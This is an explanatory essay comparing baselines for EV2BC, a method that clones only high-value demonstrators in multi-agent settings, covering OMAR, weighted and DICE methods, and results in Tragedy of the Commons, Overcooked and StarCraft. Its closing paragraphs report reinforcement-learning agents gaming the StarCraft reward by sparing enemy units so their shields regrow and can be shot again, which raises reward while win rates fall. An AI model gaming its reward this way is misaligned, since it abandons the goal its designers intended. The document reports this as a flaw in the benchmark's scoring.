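Suppose a clone of selected drivers has two incidents per hundred journeys. To find out whether the selection helped, a researcher needs to compare the clone with baselines, which are policies that learn from the same recordings in other ways. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared EV2BC with three: cloning all the data (BC), cloning the high-scoring groups (Group-BC), and OMAR, an offline reinforcement learning method. BC ignores the scores, while Group-BC and OMAR use each trajectory's score. EV2BC also uses information about which recordings come from the same agent, or from agents who behave alike.

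### Cloning everyone and cloning the successful groups

If EV2BC outperforms BC, selection helped, but the comparison doesn't show why, because EV2BC learns from both better and fewer demonstrators. Having fewer styles to average can help a clone by itself. When Pan and colleagues cloned mixtures of a good and a bad policy, the clones of evenly mixed data did worse than the clones of data that came mostly from the bad policy. In Tragedy of the Commons, Franzmeyer and colleagues cloned only the agents whose Exchange Value was above the 90th percentile. With 12 demonstrators, this leaves one or two agents, and a clone of almost any one or two would behave more consistently than a clone of all twelve.

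Group-BC is a more demanding baseline because it already uses the scores. If EV2BC does better, knowing who contributed helped beyond knowing which groups did well. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the same percentile cutoff for trajectories in Group-BC and agents in EV2BC: the 90th in Tragedy of the Commons, the 67th in StarCraft and the 50th in Overcooked. This keeps the amounts of data similar, but the best threshold may differ between the methods. In the earlier example with four agents, Group-BC copied the free rider when it kept three pairs but not when it kept two. A fairer comparison would try several thresholds for each method.

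In StarCraft, filtering trajectories by group score before selecting agents significantly improved EV2BC's results. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that some agents may block all progress in low-scoring trajectories. With both filters in use, a gap between EV2BC and Group-BC shows the benefit of adding individual selection to group selection, but two filters are also stricter than one. Training Group-BC with a threshold high enough to leave the same amount of data would show whether strictness alone explains the gap.

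### OMAR and the single reward at the end

OMAR stands for offline multi-agent reinforcement learning with actor rectification, where the "actor" is the policy. Pan, Huang and colleagues introduced it in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (2022). Each agent has a *critic*, a network that estimates the total future reward $Q_i(o,a)$ if agent $i$ takes action $a$ after observation $o$. Training moves this estimate towards

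$$r + \gamma\, Q_i(o', \pi_i(o')),$$

the reward for the present step plus the discounted estimate for the next one. Each agent learns from its own observations and actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

With a fixed dataset, this procedure has a well-known flaw. The policy may prefer an action that nobody took in the recordings, and there the critic can only guess. A policy that looks for the highest estimates tends to find the guesses that are too high. OMAR therefore adds a penalty from an earlier method, conservative Q-learning:

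$$\log \sum_a \exp Q_i(o,a) \;-\; Q_i(o, a_{\text{recorded}}).$$

The penalty is small when the recorded action has by far the highest estimate. If two actions both have an estimate of 5, the penalty is 0.69. If the estimate for the unrecorded action falls to 2, the penalty drops to 0.05. Training thus lowers the estimates for actions that the data don't support.

The next step is OMAR's own contribution. A conservative critic often has several peaks, so that two quite different steering angles both look better than anything between them. Ordinary policy training moves uphill from the current action and can stop at the lower peak. OMAR instead draws random candidate actions from a normal distribution, asks the critic for their values, shifts the distribution towards the best ones and repeats this a few times. It then trains the policy to maximise

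$$(1-\lambda)\,Q_i(o,\pi_i(o)) \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert \pi_i(o) - \hat a_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the best candidate and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it attracts the policy. This search is most useful with continuous actions. A cook in Overcooked has only six actions, and a program can simply compare all six.

OMAR normally learns from a reward at every step. Franzmeyer and colleagues have only one score per episode, so they set every reward to zero except the last, which equals the score. This makes learning much harder. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a score of 100 at the end of a 400-step episode is worth only 1.8 at the first step, and the difference between scores of 100 and 80 shrinks to 0.36. The critic has to learn that difference through a chain of 399 other estimates, each with its own error.

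A less obvious problem is that the state of the kitchen doesn't show how many soups the pair has served. Suppose a cook serves a soup at step 100, and the kitchen is then in the same state as in another episode where nobody has served anything. The critic gives both situations the same estimate, which is also the target for the action of serving. Much of the credit for the soup therefore goes to other episodes that pass through that state. Adding a running total of soups to the input would solve this, but that requires more data than the final score.

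A low result for OMAR therefore shows that this method can't use a final score directly, but not that offline reinforcement learning is generally worse than filtered cloning. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain a low result, since Franzmeyer and colleagues tried three values for each of four settings and chose the best by its evaluation results. A researcher without a simulator couldn't choose settings this way. They report OMAR's scores only for Overcooked. They left it out of Tragedy of the Commons because the policies there are rule-based, and out of StarCraft because it did significantly worse than BC.

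A stronger version would first turn the score into a reward for each step. The simplest way is to divide the score equally, so each step of a 400-step episode with a score of 100 gets a reward of 0.25. Serving a soup would then get a reward based on the score of its own episode. A researcher can also train a model to estimate the rewards. Bui and colleagues included a baseline of this kind in their StarCraft experiments, and it roughly matched or beat the best clone on most maps.

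### Controls for quantity, consistency and skill

Two further training runs would help to explain a gap between EV2BC and BC. Franzmeyer and colleagues don't report either of them.

One baseline clones the same number of demonstrators as EV2BC selects, but chooses them at random, like the random selections in Xu and colleagues' robot experiments. The random draw should pick whole demonstrators instead of single steps, because a sample of steps would still average over everyone's style and would control only for the amount of data. One draw is not enough when the selection is small. With twelve agents, there are 66 possible pairs. A lookup table for Tragedy of the Commons takes only minutes to compute, so a researcher could clone every pair and see where EV2BC's choice ranks.

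The other run selects demonstrators by their true quality, which is possible with simulated data. In the simulated Overcooked datasets, a number between −1 and 1 sets how each cook plays. A cook at 1 is nearly optimal, and a cook at −1 works against its partner, for example by standing in front of the counter. One dataset has 75 cooks at 1 and 25 at −1. EV2BC keeps the top half, so it discards 25 good cooks even if its estimates are perfect. A clone of all 75 good cooks would show how much performance EV2BC loses from discarding good cooks and from errors in its estimates. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the number to check the Exchange Values, which correlated strongly with it, but not to select training data.

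*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses a similar reference to evaluate a method that learns to avoid unsafe behaviour. It compares the competing methods with a policy trained on the true rewards and safety costs, which none of them receive. Such a reference is not a strict upper limit, because another method can beat it if the reference policy's training went badly or if a clone of the best individuals plays poorly with copies of itself.

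Reporting the dataset's own scores takes no extra work. Franzmeyer and colleagues give them for the simulated kitchens, apparently on the game's scale of 20 points per soup. In Cramped Room with 25 adversarial cooks, the mean score was 16.9 and the best was 160. In Coordination Ring, the mean was 3 and the best was 80. A clone that scored 40 in Cramped Room would more than double the mean but reach only a quarter of the best score.

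About 44 per cent of random pairs from this pool include at least one adversarial cook, whereas a clone plays with a copy of itself. The clone can therefore beat the mean score by having a better partner, even if it plays no better than a typical good cook. The best score from a large number of episodes is partly luck, so the average of the top tenth would be a steadier target.

### Weighting examples instead of removing them

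EV2BC gives every demonstrator a weight of 1 or 0. Weighted cloning gives each example a weight of its own, so that doubtful data still count for a little:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

A common way to set the weights is to train a discriminator to distinguish known good examples from the rest. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) and two related methods, ISW-BC and ILID, as working this way. These methods weight an action mainly by how much it resembles expert behaviour, while the DICE methods also account for where the action leads.

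MisoDICE shows how this works. Its discriminator estimates how much more common a state and joint action are in the expert data than in all the data. Bui and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio as a reward $r$ and train a value function $\nu$ that estimates how good each state is in the long run. From these they calculate

$$A = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s), \qquad w = \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{1+\alpha} - 1\right),$$

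where $s'$ is the next state. The last step is weighted cloning with the weights $w$.

Suppose the reckless driver is in the middle of a junction after the light has turned red. Careful drivers are rarely there, so let $r = -1$ and $\nu(s) = -2$. If the driver clears the junction, the next state is a normal one with a discounted value of 1. Then $A = 2$, and with $\alpha = 0.05$, the value Bui and colleagues used, the weight is 2.47. If the driver lingers and the next state's discounted value is −2, then $A = -1$ and the weight is 0.14. The clone therefore learns mainly from drivers who clear the junction, even though EV2BC might have discarded all of their data.

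Every agent in a group gets the same weight at a given moment, so a free rider benefits from a good teammate, just as in Group-BC. Bui and colleagues show that the teammates' influence cancels out over the whole dataset if the reward is a sum of individual parts and the recorded agents choose their actions independently. Each agent's policy then depends on the value of its own actions. Independence is a strong assumption for mixed data, because agents who play well often have teammates who play well too.

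### MisoDICE on StarCraft

Bui and colleagues mixed 200 expert and 1,000 poor trajectories for each StarCraft map and removed the labels. They then chose 200 as the expert set, using a labelling process that began with the language model GPT-4o comparing 2,000 pairs of trajectories. This set can include poor trajectories, so "selected" describes it better than "expert".

Their clones minimise a combination of two losses:

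$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[\log \pi(a\mid o)] \;-\; (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\log \pi(a\mid o)].$$

With $\beta = 0$ the clone learns from all the data equally, and with $\beta = 1$ it learns only from the selected trajectories. The selected trajectories are also part of the full dataset, so at $\beta = 0.5$ they account for about 58 per cent of the total weight if all trajectories are equally long. The table gives average returns over four training runs for two maps, with the percentage of battles won in brackets. In 2c_vs_64zg, two large walking machines face 64 small, fast creatures. Protoss 5_vs_5, from SMACv2, has five units on each side.

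| Method | 2c_vs_64zg | Protoss 5_vs_5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of all the data | 8.5 (0.2) | 9.2 (13.8) |
| Clone with equal weighting | 9.7 (0.5) | 11.7 (17.5) |
| Clone of the selected trajectories | 12.6 (8.9) | 10.2 (14.2) |
| Reinforcement learning with an estimated reward | 14.0 (10.6) | 11.6 (15.6) |
| MisoDICE | 16.4 (13.0) | 12.4 (20.7) |

Strict filtering gave the best clone on the first map but not on the second. The second result was more typical, since equal weighting had the highest return of the three clones on 16 of the 19 maps. MisoDICE had the highest return on every map, though it tied on one. It used the same selected trajectories as the clones, so its lead suggests that the remaining data are useful if the weights are good. MisoDICE still lost about four out of five battles on protoss 5_vs_5.

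Coverage is one possible explanation, since battles in SMACv2 vary much more than those on 2c_vs_64zg and 200 trajectories therefore leave out more situations. But coverage can't fully explain the result, because equal weighting also did better on two of the four older maps. Labelling mistakes may also contribute. If the selected set contains poor trajectories and the rest contains some expert ones, relying on the selection alone hurts performance more.

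Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment with the true labels. The three clones, in the same order as in the table, had returns of 11.7, 11.3 and 13.1 on 2c_vs_64zg, and 13.3, 12.6 and 12.0 on protoss 5_vs_5. Strict filtering again helped on the first map and hurt on the second, even without labelling mistakes. The clone of all the data doesn't use labels, yet its return rose from 8.5 to 11.7 on the first map and from 9.2 to 13.3 on the second. Something else must have changed between the two experiments, and Bui and colleagues don't explain what, so comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons between them. With the true labels, the clone of all the data and the clone of the experts each had the highest return outright on eight maps, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

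MisoDICE also benefited from information that someone with a truly unlabelled dataset wouldn't have. When its designers varied the size of the selected set from 50 to 1,200 trajectories, 200 worked best on all 19 maps, which is exactly the number of expert trajectories they had put in. On 2c_vs_64zg, selecting 400 instead lowered MisoDICE's return from 16.4 to 9.7, below that of the clone trained on the 200 selected trajectories.

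MisoDICE is a strong baseline to compare with Group-BC, but these experiments don't test the problem that EV2BC addresses. The quality labels apply to whole trajectories, and a poor trajectory has no agent known to be good whose actions could be kept for imitation. A direct comparison would need teams that mix good and bad agents, such as those in the StarCraft data of Franzmeyer and colleagues.

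### Labelling behaviour with its score

Another way to keep the bad data is to tell the network which data are bad. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) scored passages of training text, for example for offensive language, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model learned to continue both kinds of text, and they supplied the "good" marker when using it. Among the training methods they compared, this gave the best balance between avoiding unwanted text and keeping the model's abilities. It also worked better than ordinary training followed by correction. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues marked harmful passages and steered the model away from text that it would mark as harmful.

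The same idea works for driving or cooking if the network receives the group's score, or just "good" or "bad", as an extra input. A lookup table trained this way would match Group-BC, because its entries for "good" would contain exactly the data that Group-BC keeps. A neural network can benefit because it also learns from the bad episodes how the kitchen works and what its inputs mean. Comparing it with Group-BC would therefore show whether the discarded data help the network learn, even though the behaviour in them isn't worth copying.

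Labels based on outcomes also mark bad behaviour as good when it happens to end well. Suppose 10 per cent of drivers run a red light, and one in five of them has a collision. Out of 100 journeys, 98 end well, and in 8 of those the driver ran the light. A policy cloned from those 98 journeys would still run the light 8.2 per cent of the time. Group-BC has the same weakness. The Exchange Value can do better if each driver appears in many journeys, because it compares averages, and a driver who often runs red lights will have a worse average even if most of their journeys end well.

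As Franzmeyer and colleagues note, Korbak and colleagues scored the behaviour of one agent at a time. With group scores, a free rider gets the same "good" label as the teammate who did the work. An extension could instead give the network each demonstrator's estimated Exchange Value. Comparing this with EV2BC would test whether labelling harmful agents works better than removing them.

### Learning from examples of what to avoid

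Behavioural cloning trains a policy only on examples to imitate. If a filter removes the reckless drivers, the training data contains no examples of reckless driving, but also no evidence against it. Some recent methods therefore learn from recordings marked as undesirable, such as accident reports.

Hoang and colleagues proposed ContraDICE, which looks for the policy that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{G}) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{B}),$$

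where $d^{\pi}$, $d^{G}$ and $d^{B}$ are the occupancies of the policy, the good examples and the bad examples. The minus sign pushes the policy away from the bad examples. Subtracting a divergence can make a problem very hard to solve, because it may create many separate minima. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective stays convex, with no such false minima, as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1. The good examples must then count for at least as much as the bad ones.

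The method gives each state-action pair a reward based on how common it is in the good examples and in the bad examples, each compared with the good and unlabelled recordings combined. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action that is twice as common in the good examples as in the combined recordings, and four times as common in the bad examples, has a reward of $\log 2 - 0.5 \log 4 = 0$. If it is instead half as common in the bad examples, the reward is $\log 2 - 0.5 \log 0.5 \approx 1.04$.

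Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 single-agent datasets for simulated bodies, hands and a kitchen robot. For each locomotion dataset, they used one good trajectory, ten bad ones and a large unlabelled set that included 30 expert trajectories. They built the other datasets similarly. The scores below are averages on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores about 100.

| Method | Marked examples it uses | Average score |
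|---|---|---|
| Clone of the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
| Clone of the good trajectory | Good | 2.9 |
| ContraDICE without bad examples | Good | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC, adapted to use both | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

The clone of the good trajectory was trained on perfectly pure data, but very little of it. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of ContraDICE, because they differ mainly in whether they use the bad examples. Using them added about 15 points. The poor results of SafeDICE and the adapted DWBC show that bad examples don't help much if the algorithm uses them badly.

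SafeMIL doesn't need any examples marked as good. Burnwal and colleagues gave it 50 trajectories marked as unsafe and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. An unlabelled trajectory may be just as bad as a marked one, so comparing one with the other would often mislead. SafeMIL therefore compares sets of trajectories. If 20 per cent of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a random set of 16 contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97 per cent. SafeMIL learns a cost for each state and action so that sets of marked trajectories have higher costs than sets of unlabelled ones. It then clones the unlabelled data, weighting each trajectory by a factor that falls exponentially with its total cost.

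On three tasks with a speed limit, SafeMIL was safer than the other imitation methods and lost little or no reward. On one navigation task, a simpler way of learning the weights produced a safer policy than SafeMIL did. Weighting single steps instead of whole trajectories made little difference on the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues tried it.

The same three researchers took another approach in a separate paper. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, clone all the data and add a penalty for the long-term cost of the policy's own actions:

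$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}[\log \pi(a\mid s)] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[\,Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\,].$$

Here $Q_c$ is a critic like OMAR's, but it estimates future cost instead of reward. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones. On the six tasks tested, plain cloning of all the data reached a high reward at a high cost, while OSIL came close to the safety of a reference policy trained with the true labels. On one task, OSIL's results gradually got worse as the number of unsafe examples fell from 50 to 5. OSIL also assumes that nearly all the recordings show people who are good at the task, even if they are unsafe, so it suits recordings of fast, careless drivers better than recordings of cooks who never finish a soup.

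All three methods were designed for a single agent, and using them with group scores could teach the wrong behaviour. For example, a careful driver brakes hard mainly when somebody else runs a red light, so hard braking will be common in journeys that end badly. A method that treats every action in those journeys as undesirable would teach the policy not to brake. Exchange Values could help by identifying the responsible demonstrators, whose recordings would then serve as the undesirable examples. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest better use of undesired behaviour as future work, but their comparison doesn't include a method of this kind.

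### The baselines side by side

| Baseline | Data and labels it uses | What a gap between it and EV2BC shows |
|---|---|---|
| BC | All trajectories, no scores | Whether selection helps at all |
| Group-BC | High-scoring trajectories | Whether selecting individuals beats selecting outcomes |
| OMAR | All trajectories, with the score as the last reward | Whether this form of offline reinforcement learning can use the score directly |
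| Offline reinforcement learning with a reward per step | All trajectories, with rewards estimated from scores or comparisons | Whether OMAR's difficulty lies in the late reward |
| Random demonstrators | As many demonstrators as EV2BC keeps | Whether the choice matters, beyond having fewer styles and less data |
| Selection by true quality | The demonstrators known to be good | How much errors in the Exchange Values and the threshold cost |
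| Dataset mean and best score | No training | How the policy compares with the recorded groups |
| Weighted cloning and DICE methods | All trajectories, usually with some marked as good | Whether removing data beats giving them less weight |
| Cloning with score labels | All trajectories, with the score as an input | Whether removing bad behaviour beats labelling it |
| Learning from undesirable examples | Unlabelled trajectories and some marked as bad | Whether leaving out bad behaviour is enough to avoid it |

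## Running the comparison on three multi-agent benchmarks

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the methods in 15 settings: six in Tragedy of the Commons, six in Overcooked and three in StarCraft. EV2BC, which clones only the individuals with high Exchange Values, had the highest average score in 14 of them. Its lead over the next best method ranged from almost tenfold to less than 5 per cent.

| | Tragedy of the Commons | Overcooked | StarCraft |
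|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 12 or 120 agents with fixed rules | 100 simulated cooks, or anonymous people | 200 trained policies per battle |
| Group size | 3 or 10 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| Desirability score | Final pool, total consumption or lowest consumption | Soups | The game's built-in reward |
| EV2BC clones agents above the | 90th percentile | 50th percentile | 67th percentile |

They chose the percentiles based on how much data was available for each environment. In every setting, they trained a single policy, gave a copy to each agent, and measured the group's score. They repeated this with five random seeds, and the ± figures below are standard deviations.

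Before training any clones, they checked the Exchange Values using recordings of every possible group. In Tragedy of the Commons, agents that took more generally had lower values, and agents that took the average of what the others took had less extreme values. Removing more groups from the data increased the error in the estimated values, which was largest when every agent had a new identifier in each episode.

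Clustering the agents by behaviour reduced this error significantly. In the two simpler environments, an agent's behaviour was described by how often it took each action in the most common states. The final clustering was the one, out of many tried, that gave the highest variance in Exchange Values.

### Tragedy of the Commons

The shared pool starts at 200 units and grows by a quarter at each step, which creates a tipping point. If the agents together take $C$ units at every step, the pool after $t$ steps is

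$$x_t = 4C + (200 - 4C)\cdot 1.25^{t},$$

as long as it hasn't run out. At $C = 50$ the agents take exactly what grows back. Below that the pool grows faster and faster, and above it the pool shrinks faster and faster.

One heavy user can therefore decide the outcome for everybody. Three agents who take 5 units each leave a pool of about 7,830 after 18 steps. If one of them takes 30 instead, the pool still grows, but only to 2,380. If that agent takes 50, the pool is empty at the ninth step, and the two moderate agents get nothing from then on. Agents that copy the average of the others make the pool run out sooner. If one agent takes 50, another takes 5, and a third takes nothing at first and then the average of the other two, which is 27.5, the pool is empty at the sixth step.

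| Demonstrators and score | BC | Group-BC | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 agents, final pool | 2,694 ± 139 | 5,324 ± 211 | 10,577 ± 307 |
| 12 agents, total consumption | 50.6 | 100.0 ± 20.1 | 342.8 ± 49.4 |
| 12 agents, lowest consumption | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 4.6 ± 1.0 | 44.2 ± 6.4 |
| 120 agents, final pool | 2,029 ± 61 | 3,401 ± 101 | 8,123 ± 601 |
| 120 agents, total consumption | 38.9 ± 10.4 | 77.1 ± 14.1 | 270.0 ± 50.0 |
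| 120 agents, lowest consumption | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 3.5 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 7.1 |

In all six rows, EV2BC's lead is far larger than the variation between runs. With 12 demonstrators, its final pool is twice the size of Group-BC's and almost four times the size of BC's. The relative gain is largest for the agent that consumes least, whose score under EV2BC is more than nine times its score under Group-BC.

This environment suits EV2BC unusually well, though. In the formula above, the final pool falls linearly with $C$, the sum of what the agents take. Over 18 steps, each extra unit an agent takes per step reduces the final pool by 218 units, whoever the other agents are. Individual contributions therefore add up, as the clustering method assumes. They stop adding up when the pool runs out, or when agents adjust their consumption to the pool or to one another, as some of the rules require.

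The equal percentiles also put Group-BC at a disadvantage. Twelve agents can form 220 groups of three. If the data contain all of them, Group-BC keeps the top 22. Six agents can form only 20 groups of three, so the top 22 must include at least seven agents. Group-BC therefore averages over more than half of the demonstrators, while EV2BC clones one or two. Keeping only the best group would match EV2BC more closely. Group-BC would still clone three agents, but it might well do much better on the final pool, since the best group probably consists of the three lightest users.

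The columns of scores are reliable for comparing methods, but the different scores can't all be in the same units. BC ignores the scores, so its policy should be the same in the first two rows. Taking a unit reduces the final pool most at the first step, because that unit then never grows. Even if the BC agents took all 50.6 units at the first step, they would leave 199.4 of the 250, and the final pool would be 80 per cent of an untouched one. EV2BC's final pool could then be at most 1.25 times BC's, but it is 3.9 times as large. Perhaps the consumption figures are averages per step, or the runs for different scores had different lengths.

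### Overcooked with simulated cooks

Franzmeyer and colleagues used a planning program to create two pools of 100 cooks for each of the two kitchens. The *adversarial* pool has 75 near-optimal cooks and 25 adversarial ones. In the *varied* pool, the cooks' behaviour is spread evenly between these two extremes. The third dataset for each kitchen contains the games Carroll and colleagues recorded between people. Scores are in points, with 20 for each soup.

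| Kitchen and demonstrators | BC | Group-BC | OMAR | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, varied | 10.8 ± 2.1 | 54.2 ± 5.5 | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 91.6 ± 12.1 |
| Cramped Room, adversarial | 40.8 ± 12.7 | 64.8 ± 7.6 | 25.6 ± 8.9 | 104.2 ± 10.3 |
| Cramped Room, people | 153.3 ± 11.5 | 163.3 ± 6.1 | 12.5 ± 4.5 | 170.9 ± 6.8 |
| Coordination Ring, varied | 15.4 ± 4.5 | 24.0 ± 4.7 | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 30.2 ± 6.9 |
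| Coordination Ring, adversarial | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 14.6 ± 2.5 | 9.5 ± 3.5 | 12.4 ± 2.7 |
| Coordination Ring, people | 104.9 ± 12.4 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 12.4 ± 6.0 | 114.9 ± 5.1 |

In Cramped Room, selecting individuals made a large difference. With the adversarial pool, two copies of the EV2BC policy served about five soups per game, compared with three for Group-BC and two for BC. With the varied pool, where a larger share of the cooks played badly, EV2BC scored more than eight times as much as BC.

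Group-BC could in principle have avoided the adversarial cooks, because about 56 per cent of random pairs from that pool contain two near-optimal cooks, enough to fill the better half of the games. Its much lower score suggests that the better half also included pairs with an adversary, and that many pairs of good cooks scored no better than those pairs.

EV2BC came first in every setting except Coordination Ring with the adversarial pool, where it scored 12.4 and Group-BC scored 14.6. The difference is about a tenth of a soup and smaller than either standard deviation, so it may be due to chance. Both policies served fewer than one soup per game on average, which makes this setting a poor test of either.

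If the difference is real, it may be because the same 50th-percentile threshold was much stricter for Group-BC than for EV2BC. The recorded games had a mean score of 3, and a game with any soup at all scores at least 20, so at least 85 per cent of the games must have scored zero. The 50th percentile is therefore zero, and Group-BC, which keeps only games that score *above* the percentile, would have kept the 15 per cent or less in which somebody served a soup. EV2BC would still have kept half of the cooks, along with all their failed games.

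### Clones that outscored their demonstrators

The adversarial dataset for Cramped Room had a mean score of 16.9, but the clone trained on all the data scored 40.8. One might expect a clone that averages good and bad cooks to score about the same as their mean, or less.

The clone benefits from never having an adversarial partner, but that can't be the whole explanation. No game scores below zero, so if the pairs were random, pairs of good cooks averaged at most $16.9 / 0.56 \approx 30$ points. The clone of everyone scored higher than that, and EV2BC scored more than three times as much. The best recorded game scored 160, so good cooks could do very well together but usually didn't.

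A plausible reason is that the planning program often got stuck. In Carroll and colleagues' own planning experiments, all the agents chose their actions without randomness and often ended up in loops that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. A clone that draws its actions from learned probabilities will sooner or later break out of such a loop. The cloning code that Franzmeyer and colleagues used also included a rule that makes a stuck clone take a random action. If they left that rule on, the clones had help that the demonstrators lacked.

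The results for Coordination Ring fit this explanation. EV2BC scored 30.2 with the varied pool but only 12.4 with the adversarial pool, although the adversarial pool had far more near-optimal cooks. Those cooks may have been poor examples to imitate in a kitchen where two players have to get round each other. A plain clone of human players scored 104.9 there, so the kitchen itself isn't the obstacle.

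The voting effect, in which a clone cancels out mistakes that only a few demonstrators make, is a less likely explanation. Abreu and colleagues stress that the effect requires uncorrelated errors, but 75 of the cooks ran the same program with the same setting, so they probably got stuck in the same places.

Franzmeyer and colleagues could separate these explanations fairly easily by letting the original cooks play again with the rule for getting unstuck and testing the clones without it. If the cooks' scores rose to the clones' level, getting stuck would be the main cause.

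EV2BC scored 104.2 and BC scored 40.8 under the same conditions, so selection helped. But selection alone doesn't explain why EV2BC scored six times the dataset's mean, because BC, which uses no selection, already scored more than twice that mean.

### Overcooked with human players

EV2BC's gains are much smaller on the human data, the most realistic test in the study. In Cramped Room, it scored 11 per cent more than BC and 5 per cent more than Group-BC. In Coordination Ring, it scored 10 per cent more than BC, the next-best method.

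Franzmeyer and colleagues describe EV2BC's advantage on human data as significant, but the evidence is uneven. EV2BC led Group-BC by 7.6 points in Cramped Room and BC by 10.0 points in Coordination Ring. With five runs each and the standard deviations in the table, the standard errors of these differences are about 4.1 and 6.0, so both leads are less than two standard errors. The other two leads are clearer. EV2BC led BC by 17.6 points in Cramped Room, about three standard errors, and Group-BC by 12.7 points in Coordination Ring, about three and a half.

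The players are anonymous, so EV2BC's lead over Group-BC on these data depends entirely on clustering. The clustering seems to have added some useful information, at least in Coordination Ring.

There may have been little bad behaviour to remove. Carroll and colleagues paid people to cook together, and two copies of a clone trained on all of these players served more than seven soups per game in Cramped Room. Games between people and AI agents might test a filter better. When Carroll and colleagues later recorded such games, many participants did not try to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. They removed 41 games from that dataset. A researcher could leave the uncooperative games in and check whether Exchange Values identify the same participants that Carroll and colleagues picked out by hand.

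OMAR, the offline reinforcement learning method, performed poorly on the human data. It scored 12.5 in Cramped Room, where BC trained on the same recordings scored 153.3. Carroll and colleagues estimate that one person working alone could earn about 73 points there in a 400-step game. Two OMAR agents together earned about a sixth of that, even with settings chosen using their evaluation results.

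OMAR also did worse on the human data than on the adversarial data in the same kitchen, although people cooked far better than the simulated pairs. This may be because it learns only from the score at the end of each game. If most human pairs did reasonably well, their scores were little help in telling good actions from bad ones. The clones didn't have this problem, because they copied the actions directly.

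All these scores come from policies that play with copies of themselves, so they don't show how well the policies would play with a person. Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to play with themselves. These agents did extremely well with their own copies, but struggled to match even a plain clone when paired with a stand-in for a human player. In Coordination Ring, they usually kept moving in one direction round the loop and bumping into people until the person gave way. EV2BC may be less prone to this because it learns from human play. But its clustering could also select a group of players who all go round the same way, which would make it easier for two copies to play together but harder for a person to play with one.

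### StarCraft

Franzmeyer and colleagues built a pool of 200 demonstrators of different skill for each battle by saving policies at different stages of training and from runs with different seeds. They then recorded 100 randomly chosen teams per battle and scored each team with the game's built-in reward.

One hundred recorded teams are very few for 200 agents. In 2s3z, where two stalkers and three zealots fight an identical army, 200 agents can form about 2.5 billion teams of five. The 100 recorded teams have 500 places, so each agent appears 2.5 times on average. In 3s_vs_5z, with teams of three, the average is 1.5, and about 22 per cent of the agents never appear. If agents' contributions are additive, an agent's own skill would account for only about 40 per cent of its estimated advantage, and the rest would come from which teammates it happened to have.

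Clustering is therefore essential here. Franzmeyer and colleagues described each agent's behaviour with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that gives a word a high weight if it is frequent in one document but rare in the others. Applied to recorded play, the formula gives high weight to what distinguishes an agent and little weight to what all agents do.

The assumption that agents are interchangeable is also questionable in the battles. In 2s3z, an agent that appears twice may have commanded a stalker both times, so its estimated value reflects both its skill with stalkers and how useful stalkers are in general. A single policy can still command both stalkers and zealots, because the observations include the unit's type.

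| Battle | Group-BC | EV2BC |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 15.4 ± 2.4 | 17.4 ± 1.6 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 16.6 ± 1.9 | 20.3 ± 2.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 9.1 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 0.9 |

BC scored 12.1 on 2s3z, so Group-BC accounts for more than half of the improvement from BC to EV2BC. EV2BC's score is close to the 18.2 that Formanek and colleagues' clone of good recordings reached in the same battle, though they used different data. 6h_vs_8z, where six hydralisks face eight zealots, is one of the hardest battles in the collection, and both methods scored about half of what a winning team gets.

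The gap between Group-BC and EV2BC doesn't measure individual selection alone, because EV2BC also filtered the StarCraft recordings by group score. In 2s3z and 6h_vs_8z, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The 3.7-point lead in 3s_vs_5z is clearer, at 2.7 standard errors, but that battle has a separate problem.

The score is the total reward, but *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) defines the benchmark's goal as winning as many battles as possible. Agents earn reward for damaging the enemy, with a bonus for each kill and a larger one for winning. The total is scaled to lie between 0 and 20, but *SMAClite* (2023) points out that it can exceed 20 when enemy units recover, because agents can then earn reward for the same damage again. The enemy units in all three battles have shields that regenerate.

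In 3s_vs_5z, each zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, so the five zealots have 750 in total. Adding 10 points for each kill and 200 for the win gives 1,000, which the game scales to 20. Shooting away one regrown shield therefore earns 1 point of reward, and a team that does this four times gains as much as it would from the 4-point bonus for winning.

In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with MA-Trace soon won almost every battle in 3s_vs_5z. Later in training, their reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, apparently because they were keeping enemies alive to shoot at them again. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same behaviour in other policies, which let enemy units recover their shields when they could have killed them.

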